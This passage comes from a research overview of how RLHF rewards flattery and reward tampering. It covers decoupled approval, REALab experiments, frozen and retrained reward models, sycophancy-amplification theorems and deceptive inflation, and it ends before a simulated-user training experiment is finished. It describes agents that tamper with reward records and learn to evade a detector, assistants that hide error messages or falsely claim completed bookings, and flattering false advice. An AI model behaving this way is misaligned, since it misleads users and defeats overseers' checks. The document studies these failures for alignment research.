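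Better data could help find such features. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should intervene deliberately when they collect preferences, instead of relying on whatever comparisons are available. For the savings plan, they could show some users an answer that mentions inflation and others the same answer without it. If the second group gave higher ratings, the difference would measure how much the omission raises approval. The developers would still need another source to know that inflation belonged in the answer.

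## Decoupled, frozen and retrained feedback: what each separates and what it assumes

A developer with no outside check on the facts can still change how training uses the ratings. The developer can collect ratings on a different answer from the one the user received, or fit a reward model once and then train against it without asking anyone again. The developer can also replace the assistant after each round of feedback, using the new ratings only to train its successor. Each method blocks one way an assistant could benefit from changing its raters, but under all three, a flattering answer can still please the person who rates it.

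### Rating one action and taking another

Decoupled approval comes from research on tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. Training on the replies might teach the assistant to make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by getting them into the habit of giving high ratings.

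Their method builds on approval-direction, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. An approval-directed agent takes the action that a supervisor would rate most highly. The supervisor is expected to consider the action's long-term consequences when rating it, so the agent can maximise approval one step at a time. It gains nothing from actions that only make later ratings easier to earn. But the agent can do no better than the supervisor's foresight allows. Sound financial advice, for example, earns a low rating if the supervisor can't see why it is sound.

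An approval-directed agent can still raise its score by tampering with the rating of its current action. Suppose it can either do its work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the recorded score. The agent would then score 10 for pressing the button and only 1 for working.

Uesato and colleagues remove this advantage by drawing two actions from the policy. The agent carries out one of them, *a*, and the supervisor rates the other, *k*, which they call the query. Each training step runs as follows:

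1. In state *s*, draw *a* and *k* independently from the policy π.
2. Carry out *a*, which leads to a new state *s′*.
3. Record the supervisor's approval of *k*, including any distortion caused by *s′*.
4. Adjust the policy's parameters in proportion to the recorded score, in the direction that makes *k* more likely.

If the agent presses the button, the extra 10 points go to whichever action the supervisor is rating. If the agent chooses work and the button equally often, this adds an average of 5 points to each action's rating, so work scores 6 and pressing the button scores 5. Work leads by one point, as it would if the button did nothing.

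The general proof is short. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of the query, and let c be the distortion, which depends on *s′* but not on *k*. The expected update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because *c* depends on *a*, and the agent draws *a* and *k* independently. Its second factor is zero because probabilities always add up to 1:

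E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

So the distortion drops out on average, however large it is, and the supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering. A single update can still favour the button, and a large distortion makes the updates noisier.

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, but they had to correct for how often the agent queried each action. They describe a case in which the uncorrected algorithm converges to tampering, although it receives the same feedback. A diagram of the feedback is therefore not enough to predict what an algorithm will learn.

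### Tests in a world with movable rewards

Most simulated environments deliver rewards through a channel the agent cannot tamper with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces a three-dimensional environment without that protection. The environment stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple worth 10 points, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. For the approval methods, they simulated the supervisor with a network from an agent that had learned the task from secure rewards.

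| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

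Much of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but they did not seek them out. Adding decoupling cut the tampering rate by more than half. With policy gradients, the rate fell to 6%, the same as for the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. These figures are averages over only two training runs, though the approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs.

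The detector caught nearly all tampering by an ordinary agent that had not trained against it, but the penalty failed when an agent did train against it. That agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. If a developer penalises detected flattery, the assistant could similarly learn forms of flattery that the detector misses.

The experiment is a good test of tampering with a record. The blocks stood between the supervisor and the learning algorithm, so the agent could change a rating after the supervisor gave it but could not change the supervisor's judgement. The equivalent for a chat assistant would be altering the stored thumbs-up, whereas flattery influences the user's judgement before they click.

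### When the rated answer is the one that flatters

The proof requires the distortion to be the same for every query. This can be roughly true when the influence comes from something other than the rated answer. Suppose the person with the savings plan has just had a pleasant chat with the assistant about holidays, and would now rate any answer one point higher. If the developer asks them to rate an independently drawn answer about savings, the extra point doesn't favor any answer over another, so it cancels. Comparing two answers gives similar protection without decoupling, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between their scores.

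Cancellation fails if the earlier chat helps some answers more than others, for instance by making the user less strict about wrong arithmetic. It also fails if the rated answer is itself the source of the influence. Let g(k) be the amount by which reading answer *k* raises its rating without making the answer better. The expected update now contains an extra term:

E[g(k) ∇log π(k | s)] = ∇E[g(k)]

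This direction increases flattery and false assurance fastest, and nothing cancels it. In the savings example, answers A (candid), B (candid with praise) and C (wrong and flattering) had ratings of 2, 3 and 5 and qualities of 2, 2 and 0, so g was 0, 1 and 5. If the user acts on one answer and rates another, the answer they acted on may raise or lower all three ratings together, but C still has the highest rating.

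Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They call actions that raise the feedback specifically on queries about themselves "self-aggrandizing actions", and suggest that decoupling might still work if the agent rarely chooses them. In their setting, such an action benefits only when the agent takes it and queries it at the same step, which happens once in 10,000 steps if the policy chooses it 1% of the time.

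A flattering answer can raise its own rating without that coincidence. A supervisor can rate the action "push the block" without anyone pushing the block, but a rater has to read an answer to rate it, and reading it produces the effect. If 1% of answers flatter, 1% of the answers submitted for rating flatter, and each of them benefits. Showing the rater a neutral summary would separate judging the answer from being exposed to it, but the rating would then depend on how well someone had summarised the answer and whether the summary repeated its false claims.

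The researcher Scott Emmons describes a way to measure this kind of error in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview. His concept of "deceptive inflation" is based on how much a person overestimates the agent's performance. One of its two conditions is that this overestimate is larger than it would be under the best possible policy. The comparison subtracts mistakes that people would make anyway. In the savings example, a user's generosity to everyone doesn't affect the difference, but an assistant that switches from A to C increases it.

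Decoupling also makes the supervisor's task harder, because it requires judging the consequences of an action that nobody took. A user who followed one piece of financial advice cannot report how a different piece would have turned out, so decoupling fits poorly with hindsight feedback, in which the user rates advice after seeing its results. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval and suggest that AI systems could help supervisors provide it. Such help would reduce honest mistakes, but *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* finds that an agent under assisted oversight still has an incentive to deceive or manipulate the human.

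### Freezing the reward model

A more drastic option is to remove live raters from training. Everitt and colleagues proposed doing this for content recommenders by learning a model of users' preferences, freezing it, and using its predictions as the reward. Standard RLHF does much the same within a single round. With no live rater to influence, the system can no longer raise its reward by making a user cheerful, trusting or careless.

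Training still rewards flattery because the old ratings include whatever flattery added to them. Given enough ratings like those in the savings example, the model will predict the same scores, and a policy trained to maximise them will learn to give answer C.

Freezing the preference model does not remove the effect of mood, although Farquhar and colleagues class the frozen model as a path-specific objective with a fixed state. In the savings example, holding the reader's mood fixed lowered B's rating from 3 to 2, but freezing the model leaves it at 3. Freezing fixes the rule that converts answers into scores, and that rule includes the way praise affected past readers' moods.

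An incentive to change the rater is therefore different from a reward for persuasive features. If people suddenly became immune to praise, training on live ratings would stop giving praise extra reward once new ratings came in. A frozen reward model would keep giving it the same amount, because its scores don't depend on how people react now. If people instead became unusually responsive to a new phrase that appeared in none of the old answers, an assistant trained on live ratings could learn to use it, but a frozen model would give the phrase no extra reward unless it resembled something that past raters had liked.

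To test for a control incentive, one checks whether the reward would change if the rater's state changed while the answer stayed the same. With a frozen model, it would not. To test whether training rewards a persuasive feature, one changes the answer and checks whether its score changes. Praise can raise an answer's score even when there is no control incentive. The user who later reads answer C is misled whether or not there is one.

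Removing the incentive would protect this user if their state were stable, but training selected these answers using scores that partly reflect how strongly similar answers influenced earlier readers. Farquhar and colleagues call for research on "incentivized side-effects" of this kind, where the reward and the delicate state change together even though the agent does not use one to obtain the other. They suggest measuring their statistical dependence.

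Freezing still prevents the policy from using a live user's reactions to learn which kind of flattery works on that person, and from benefiting by lowering raters' standards over time. It also lets the developer check, before any training begins, whether adding praise to an answer raises its score.

The disadvantage of a frozen reward model is that the policy moves towards answers that the model predicts badly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this by fitting separate reward models to two halves of their comparison data. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The scores agreed at first, but later the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Some of their early policies gave exaggerated replies to sensitive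 questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. A frozen model can therefore give high scores for features that never pleased people as much as it predicts.

### Training a new model after each round

Developers can correct some of these errors by collecting ratings on the policy's latest answers. Bai and colleagues did this and called it iterated online RLHF. They used their best policy to collect new comparisons from paid annotators, added these to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They then repeated the cycle, each time training a new model instead of continuing with the old one.

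The routine was meant to collect more data on high-quality answers, which the reward models distinguished poorly. But it could also guard against manipulation. An assistant's answers may change the people who rate them, but those ratings train only its successor, so the assistant that influenced the raters receives no reward for doing so.

The frozen reward model already provides this protection within a round. To see what starting again adds, consider the policy that best satisfies the standard RLHF objective. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the known formula for it:

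π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers are flattering, flattering answers score half a point higher than candid ones, and β is 1. After one round, about 15% of answers are flattering. If the developer starts each round from the original model and the reward stays the same, the share will be about 15% after every round.

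Starting again each round prevents flattery from building up. If the developer instead continues from the latest policy and measures the KL penalty from there, the factor applies again each round, and flattery reaches 58% after five rounds and 94% after ten.

It does nothing about the flattery that a single round introduces. If β were 0.1 in the same example, one round would raise flattery from 10% to 94%. Bai and colleagues set the corresponding penalty at 0.001 and thought they might not need it. Real training stops well short of the best possible policy, so the formula predicts the direction of change more reliably than its size.

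*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the two starting points over four rounds with small language models, using a much larger reward model in place of a human rater. Restarting from the original model and keeping all the earlier comparisons worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had exploited their reward model's errors too far, and in the third and fourth rounds their average score from the simulated rater never rose above zero. Even with restarts, improvements became small after three rounds, and some exploitation remained.

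These results support restarting as a remedy for errors in the reward model. They don't show that restarting reduces flattery, because each round brought the reward model closer to the simulated rater's preferences. If a real rater prefers flattery, a more accurate reward model will predict that preference better. The simulated rater also had fixed standards, so the experiment could not show what happens when answers change a rater's standards.

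### How selection brings the influence back

Flattery can also pass from one model to the next through the training data. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a process in which a model produces several outputs, users choose their favourites, and the developer trains the next model on those. They point to the image generator Midjourney, which offers users four images per request. One public dataset contains only the images that users chose to enlarge. A company that trained its next chatbot on answers with a thumbs-up would be doing something similar.

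They prove that the expected value of e^r, which rises with reward, increases in every round until nearly all outputs have the highest reward available at the start. The increase is larger when rewards vary more. If users choose from a very large number of options, *t* rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. The figures for continuing from the latest policy therefore also apply here, and flattery rises from 10% to 58% in five rounds.

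Each model in this process only imitates a selected set of examples, so starting it from new weights makes no difference. It receives no reward and doesn't learn how users reacted to its own outputs. Flattering answers spread because people chose them more often, much as a trait can spread through a population without any individual aiming at it. Bai and colleagues' routine is less exposed to this, because earlier assistants supply answers for comparison and the new policy doesn't have to imitate them. The exposure returns if the starting model has learned from earlier assistants' popular answers, for example from text on the web.

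*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis by letting users' preferences move a little in each round towards what the current model produces. If developers train only on outputs that users chose, the model can end up producing a single kind of output, which users have come to prefer. Several kinds of output could become the one that remains, and a kind that starts with a large enough advantage will.

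Restarting from the original model cannot prevent this kind of drift. In the example above, suppose reading flattering answers makes raters more receptive to them, so that the advantage of flattery grows by half a point each round. By the fifth round it is 2.5 points, and a newly trained policy flatters 58% of the time, the same rate as if the developer had never restarted. New raters for each round would help if they had not been using the same assistants in their daily lives, though they could still be flattered by the first answer they read.

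Wei and colleagues assume that preferences drift in this way and do not measure the drift in people. In their model, the remedy is to mix enough fixed reference data into every round, so that training reaches the same end point wherever it begins. The raters' preferences still affect the result, however. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, when training starts from the reference data and mixes them in at every round, the expected value of e^r stays above its level in those data as long as rewards vary. If raters reward flattery, mixing in reference data can limit how far flattery spreads, but the developer still needs a source of honest reference answers other than the ratings.

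The three methods compare as follows.

| Proposal | Path blocked | Signal kept | Assumption | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | From the action taken, through its effect on the rater or the record, to its own reward | Approval of an independently drawn action | The action taken shifts every rating equally, and raters judge accurately | Flattery and false confidence in the rated answer |
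| Frozen reward model | From new answers, through live raters, to reward | The preferences in past ratings | Past ratings reflect quality, and the model predicts new answers well | Features that swayed past raters, and errors in the model |
| New model each round | From an assistant's answers, through its raters, back to the same assistant | New ratings of recent answers | The starting model and the raters' standards do not drift | Flattery learned within a round, selected training data and lasting changes in raters |

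## Mathematical results on biased ratings: amplification, correction and what can be identified

The calculations about repeated rounds of training assumed that flattering answers score half a point higher than candid ones. Whether a reward model gives them this advantage depends on the ratings it learned from. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when the advantage arises, how far it changes an assistant's answers, and the smallest change to the reward that would cancel it. Their correction works only if the developer knows which of the user's claims are false. Other theoretical results suggest that developers can't learn this from the ratings alone.

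### When training makes an assistant agree more

Shapira and colleagues consider questions in which the user states or implies a false belief. Each possible answer either agrees with the belief (A = 1) or doesn't (A = 0). Their analysis starts from the formula given earlier for the optimal policy under the standard RLHF objective. That policy weights each answer by e^(s·r), where *r* is the reward and *s* = 1/β is the strength of training.

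After training, the average of A is E[A·e^(s·r)] / E[e^(s·r)], where both averages are over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting average gives their first theorem:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(s·r)) / E[e^(s·r)]

Training therefore makes the assistant agree with a false belief more often exactly when agreement and e^(s·r) have a positive covariance under the starting model. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ the average of e^(s·r) among those answers, and m₀ the average among the rest. The formula becomes

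change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[e^(s·r)]

If the starting model almost never agrees with the belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training changes little, unless the training is very strong or the reward heavily favours agreement.

When training is weak, e^(s·r) is close to 1 + s·r, and the agreement rate *p* changes by roughly *s* · p(1 − p) times the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. When training is strong, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the difference in means. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3, for a mean of 0.3. If the starting model agrees 40% of the time, training with a strength of 0.5 lowers agreement to 35%, but a strength of 2 raises it to 79%, because the assistant has learned to give the rare agreeing answer that scores 3. A developer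 who tested only light training would wrongly expect stronger training to reduce agreement too.

A similar theorem covers best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The change in agreement is N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the selected answer agrees with the user unless all N candidates correct the user. If 40% of the model's answers agree, selecting from four candidates would raise agreement to 87% in this case.

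### From raters' choices to a gap in reward

Reward models learn these scores from comparisons. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. The Bradley-Terry formula sets the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's score equal to the log-odds log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the chance that raters pick the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all mixed pairs. If the formula describes the raters correctly and the developer has unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. For example, if raters pick the agreeing answer in 62% of every kind of mixed pair, agreeing answers score about half a point higher on average than correcting ones.

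Raters can prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons without creating such a gap. Suppose four fifths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 65% of the time, and the remaining fifth are so crude that they win only 5% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 53% of mixed pairs. But the heavy losses count for more in log-odds, so the mean reward for agreement is 0.09 below that for correction. Weak training on these ratings would slightly reduce sycophancy.

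Real raters may not fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of inconsistent preferences in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 while the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07. They also prove that if the log-odds favour agreement strongly enough compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs, the reward gap must favour agreement too.

Raters with this bias could prefer agreement both with a user who calls a policy a disaster and with one who calls it a triumph. The bias therefore differs from a political or factual slant, and balancing the two sides of a debate in the training data would not remove it.

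### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common these gaps are using questions with known answers from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. In others the user disputed the assistant's previous answer and asked whether it was sure. A language model answered each prompt 64 times with instructions to support the user and 64 times with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

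The agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than the correcting ones for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward favoured correction for most prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user disputed an earlier answer, and similar for all three reward models. The overall effect of training also depends on the size of the reward difference for each prompt and on how often the starting model agrees, so the percentage alone isn't enough to tell whether sycophancy would rise on average.

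The measurement has other weaknesses. The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may come from a preference for an encouraging style. In one prompt, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not really a false belief. The reward models are also small compared with deployed assistants.

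Their second experiment tested whether the gaps predict the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different language model write new answers without special instructions, and used the reward model to select the best of N. As N grew, agreement rose for prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell for the others. This is expected, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers, but it shows that gaps measured on instructed answers carry over to uninstructed ones. They also found that one model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before.

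### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

Developers who cannot remove the bias from their data could instead adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues consider all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does, and choose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. They prove that this policy is unique and that ordinary training produces it if the developer subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief.

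The size of the penalty follows from the earlier formula. Subtracting λ from a reward multiplies the answer's weight by e^(−s·λ). Agreement stays at its starting level when the average weights of the two groups are equal, which requires e^(−s·λ) · m₁ = m₀, and so

λ = (1/s) · log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking among agreeing answers or among corrections. A clear correction still gets a higher reward than a muddled one, so the developer keeps the information about clarity in the ratings.

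Take a starting model that agrees with a user's false claim 40% of the time. Agreeing answers score 1.5, corrections score 1.0, and the strength of training is 2. Then m₁ = e³ ≈ 20.1 and m₀ = e² ≈ 7.4, and agreement after training is

0.4 × 20.1 / (0.4 × 20.1 + 0.6 × 7.4) ≈ 64%

The formula gives a penalty of ½ · log(e³/e²) = 0.5. This lowers the reward for agreement to 1.0, the same as for correction, and agreement returns to 40%.

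An assistant that endorses a false claim 40% of the time is still a poor adviser. The correction keeps training from raising that rate but doesn't lower it. A developer could lower it with a larger penalty. A penalty of 1 would bring agreement down to 20%, but the theorem doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

The penalty also requires a program that detects agreement. Suppose the program catches blunt agreement but misses subtler forms, such as answering within the user's mistaken assumptions. If each kind makes up half of the agreeing answers at the start, then with the penalty of 0.5, total agreement rises to 55% instead of staying at 40%, and the undetected kind doubles from 20% to about 40% of all answers. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any real detector will make mistakes and that training may exploit them.

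The developer also has to know which claims are false, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right. For the savings plan, someone would have to establish that the plan fails because it ignores inflation. The developer could then reward accuracy directly, as with the expert's score discussed earlier. The penalty requires somewhat less of the developer, who needs to label only the user's claim and can leave the rest of the judgement to the ratings.

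A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work for new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which holds agreement steady only on average. For example, two equally common prompts might both start at 40% agreement, with the reward favouring agreement by one point on the first and not at all on the second. At a strength of 2, a shared penalty of about 0.55 keeps the average at 40%, but agreement rises to 62% on the first prompt and falls to 18% on the second.

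In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result to choose among up to 32 answers. To test this, they asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. Choosing answers by the original reward made the feedback depend more on the user's stated opinion, while choosing by the adjusted reward made it depend less.

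Papadatos and Freedman tested feedback on poems, which should not change with the user's opinion of the poem, so they did not need to know whether any claim was false. This makes their test easier than the savings case, where agreeing with the user would be right if the plan were sound. They left for later work how much the penalty worsens other qualities, and they warn that such probes can be brittle. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested whether their smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

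Another approach changes how training interprets the ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the assumption about how rationally the rater chose, and finds that this improves reward learning even when bias is detected imperfectly. It also warns of paternalism if a language model decides what is true despite a person's explicit feedback. For example, a user who enjoys praise and says so may not be making a mistake.

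### When the rater wrote the question

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, or because they share the user's false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic assistants than training on ratings from independent people. This matters for chat products because nearly every thumbs-up comes from the person who asked.

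Causal inference offers another reason to worry about these ratings. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* sets out three assumptions that together let a developer predict how people would rate answers they have not seen:

- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those answers.
- *Unconfoundedness*: which texts people rate is unrelated to what they would prefer.
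- *Positivity*: every relevant combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

Unconfoundedness can easily fail when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their clicks might learn to score jargon highly for specialised questions, even when the user is a patient who would prefer plain language.

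*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* includes a case study with two kinds of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each kind rated only prompts typical of its own aim, none of the three reward models tested reached 55% accuracy on prompts typical of the other aim, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts.

A second experiment concerned positivity. The reward was a weighted sum of an answer's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. When these qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, the reward model was 67.8% accurate on new answers with the same correlation, but 59.7% accurate on answers where the correlation was negative. Something similar could happen if pleasant answers in the training data were usually accurate. The reward model would have little evidence about which quality users had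 approved of, and it would make errors when training produced answers that were pleasant but wrong.

Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the confounding, and deliberately varying the answers, as described earlier, would improve positivity. Neither would correct for flattery that nearly everyone rates too highly.

### Raters who see only part of the work

The results so far assume that the rater has read everything there is to judge. But assistants increasingly search the web, run programs and use other software, and users often see only a summary before rating the result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation and introduces the concept of deceptive inflation, which Scott Emmons discussed in the AXRP interview.

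In their model, the rater sees an observation such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and rates according to the expected value under that belief. Standard training treats the ratings as if the rater had seen everything, so it favours policies whose results look good. For any policy, let J be its true average value and J_obs its average value as it appears to the rater. The difference between them is

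J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J. Its J_obs − J is therefore larger, which means that either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the overestimate grows and apparent performance improves. They call it overjustification when the underestimate shrinks but true performance falls, because the assistant has given up some of that performance to make a good impression. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if each situation always produces the same observation.

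One of their examples shows how little trust is needed for deception to pay. An assistant installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and then tries to install a second program. A visible failure costs 5 points, leaving a total of −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and the rater would deduct a further *d* points for a failure hidden in this way. After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver installation succeeded, exactly as if the assistant had stopped there. If the rater thinks there is a probability *h* that such a log hides a failure, its apparent value is 1 − h(5 + d). Hiding the failure therefore pays whenever

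1 − h(5 + d) > −4, or h < 5 / (5 + d)

With *d* = 1, the assistant learns to hide errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a quiet log conceals one.

A rater's suspicion can also cause trouble. In another example, the second program installs silently by default, but the assistant can print a long log that the rater doesn't want to read. Installation succeeds 90% of the time, and printing the long log loses the assistant 1 point. If the rater believes the chance of success after a quiet log is below 70%, the assistant prints the long log as proof. If the rater believes it is above 70%, the assistant skips the installation and relies on the rater to assume it probably succeeded. No level of trust leads to the best behaviour, which is to install the program quietly.

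A developer who knew exactly what raters believe after each observation could correct for the bias in their ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where standard training had failed, and the correction produced the best policy in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ratings did not fully determine the rewards. This ambiguity arises when several events look the same to the rater. The ratings then determine only an average over those events, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is, and many sets of rewards can produce the same average. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developer's model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of these belief models further.

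The model fits ordinary chat less well than it fits an assistant that acts out of the user's sight. The owner of the savings plan can read the whole answer but cannot observe whether it is true. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, and they leave aside assistants that directly tell the user how things turned out, so their model does not readily cover a case where the truth is the hidden event and the answer is the observation. A chat assistant chooses the words from which the user forms a belief, which gives it more ways to mislead than an assistant that can only hide error messages. Showing more of its work would not help a user who cannot check the advice.

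### What choices can reveal about a biased user

Correcting for bias requires knowing what the bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot be identified from behaviour alone, however many ratings are collected. Suppose the savings user always approves of flattering answers. Their clicks would be the same whether they want flattery and choose well, want accuracy but are misled by flattery, or dislike flattery and consistently choose the opposite of what they want.

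The proof is that for any behaviour and any set of preferences, some decision rule turns those preferences into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. An explanation with both the preferences and the decision rule reversed is about as simple as the sensible one, and an explanation in which people want whatever they do is among the simplest of all. Developers therefore have to add assumptions that cannot come from the clicks, for example that people who ask about retirement want to know whether their money will last. Such assumptions are often reasonable, and people often agree in their judgements of one another's irrationality.

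Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, reach a related result for a specific kind of user, and also find a case where bias can be detected. They use a bandit model, in which a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the outcomes. An observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. A user with a static bias sometimes misperceives what happened, at rates that never change. If this user perceives a real success as a success with probability *u*, and a failure as a success with probability *v*, then an option with a true success rate μ appears to succeed at the rate

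ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

An unbiased user whose options actually succeed at the rate ν would have the same experiences, draw the same conclusions and make the same choices as the biased user. With *u* = 0.75 and *v* = 0.15, for example, true success rates of 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% look like 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% to the biased user. Biechy and colleagues simulated users like these and tried several methods of telling biased from unbiased users by their choices. Each method was right about half the time, no better than guessing. More data cannot help, because both users produce the same patterns of choices.

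Users with confirmation bias, by contrast, discount an option's failures more heavily the more they already believe in it, so they can keep choosing a poor option. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by failing to choose the best option, and some never switched away from a poor one.

An observer can use the same stubbornness to detect the bias. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user soon abandons it, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, this separated the two types reliably after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the choices, and after 27 when users chose freely. The method works only if the biased user is already confident in the option. It can also fail for static bias, because if the biased user never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures look the same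 to both users and the observer can't tell them apart. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

Chat ratings differ from this model in several ways. The simulated user chooses among options and experiences the results, whereas someone rating financial advice usually does so before there are any results. The simulated user also follows a fixed learning rule, and nobody is trying to persuade them. The impossibility result depends on the observer not knowing the outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who could see the outcomes learned which users were biased. A developer who knows the correct answers to users' questions is in a similar position, because a user's approval of a wrong answer is then evidence of a mistake.

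The intervention is harder to transfer to real users. Biechy and colleagues think sixteen failures in a row would drive them away, and they want a strict ban on fabricating outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests with consenting participants, using counter-evidence the participants can check. For the savings plan, a test could show the user a correct inflation calculation and check whether they still approve of the answer that left out inflation.

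## Training experiments with simulated users

Developers seldom know how an assistant's advice turned out in real conversations, so they often cannot tell when users approve of bad advice. Researchers who simulate the users can tell, because they decide whether a booking went through or a television has the feature a shopper wants. Two teams have trained language models on simulated approval and measured what else changed. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on simulated thumbs-up ratings, and it learned to claim bookings it had not made and to encourage drug use. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that when simulated shoppers rated a chatbot straight after talking to it, training raised their satisfaction but made their purchases worse. When the shoppers saw a simulated outcome before rating, training improved their purchases.

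### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. They had another language model write about 128,000 opening situations, such as a message from someone trying to stop gambling. The assistant replied, and a language model playing the user rated the reply from 1 to 10. In most settings this simulated user was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each round of training had four steps:

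1. Run new conversations with the current assistant.
2. Average the simulated user's ratings over each conversation.
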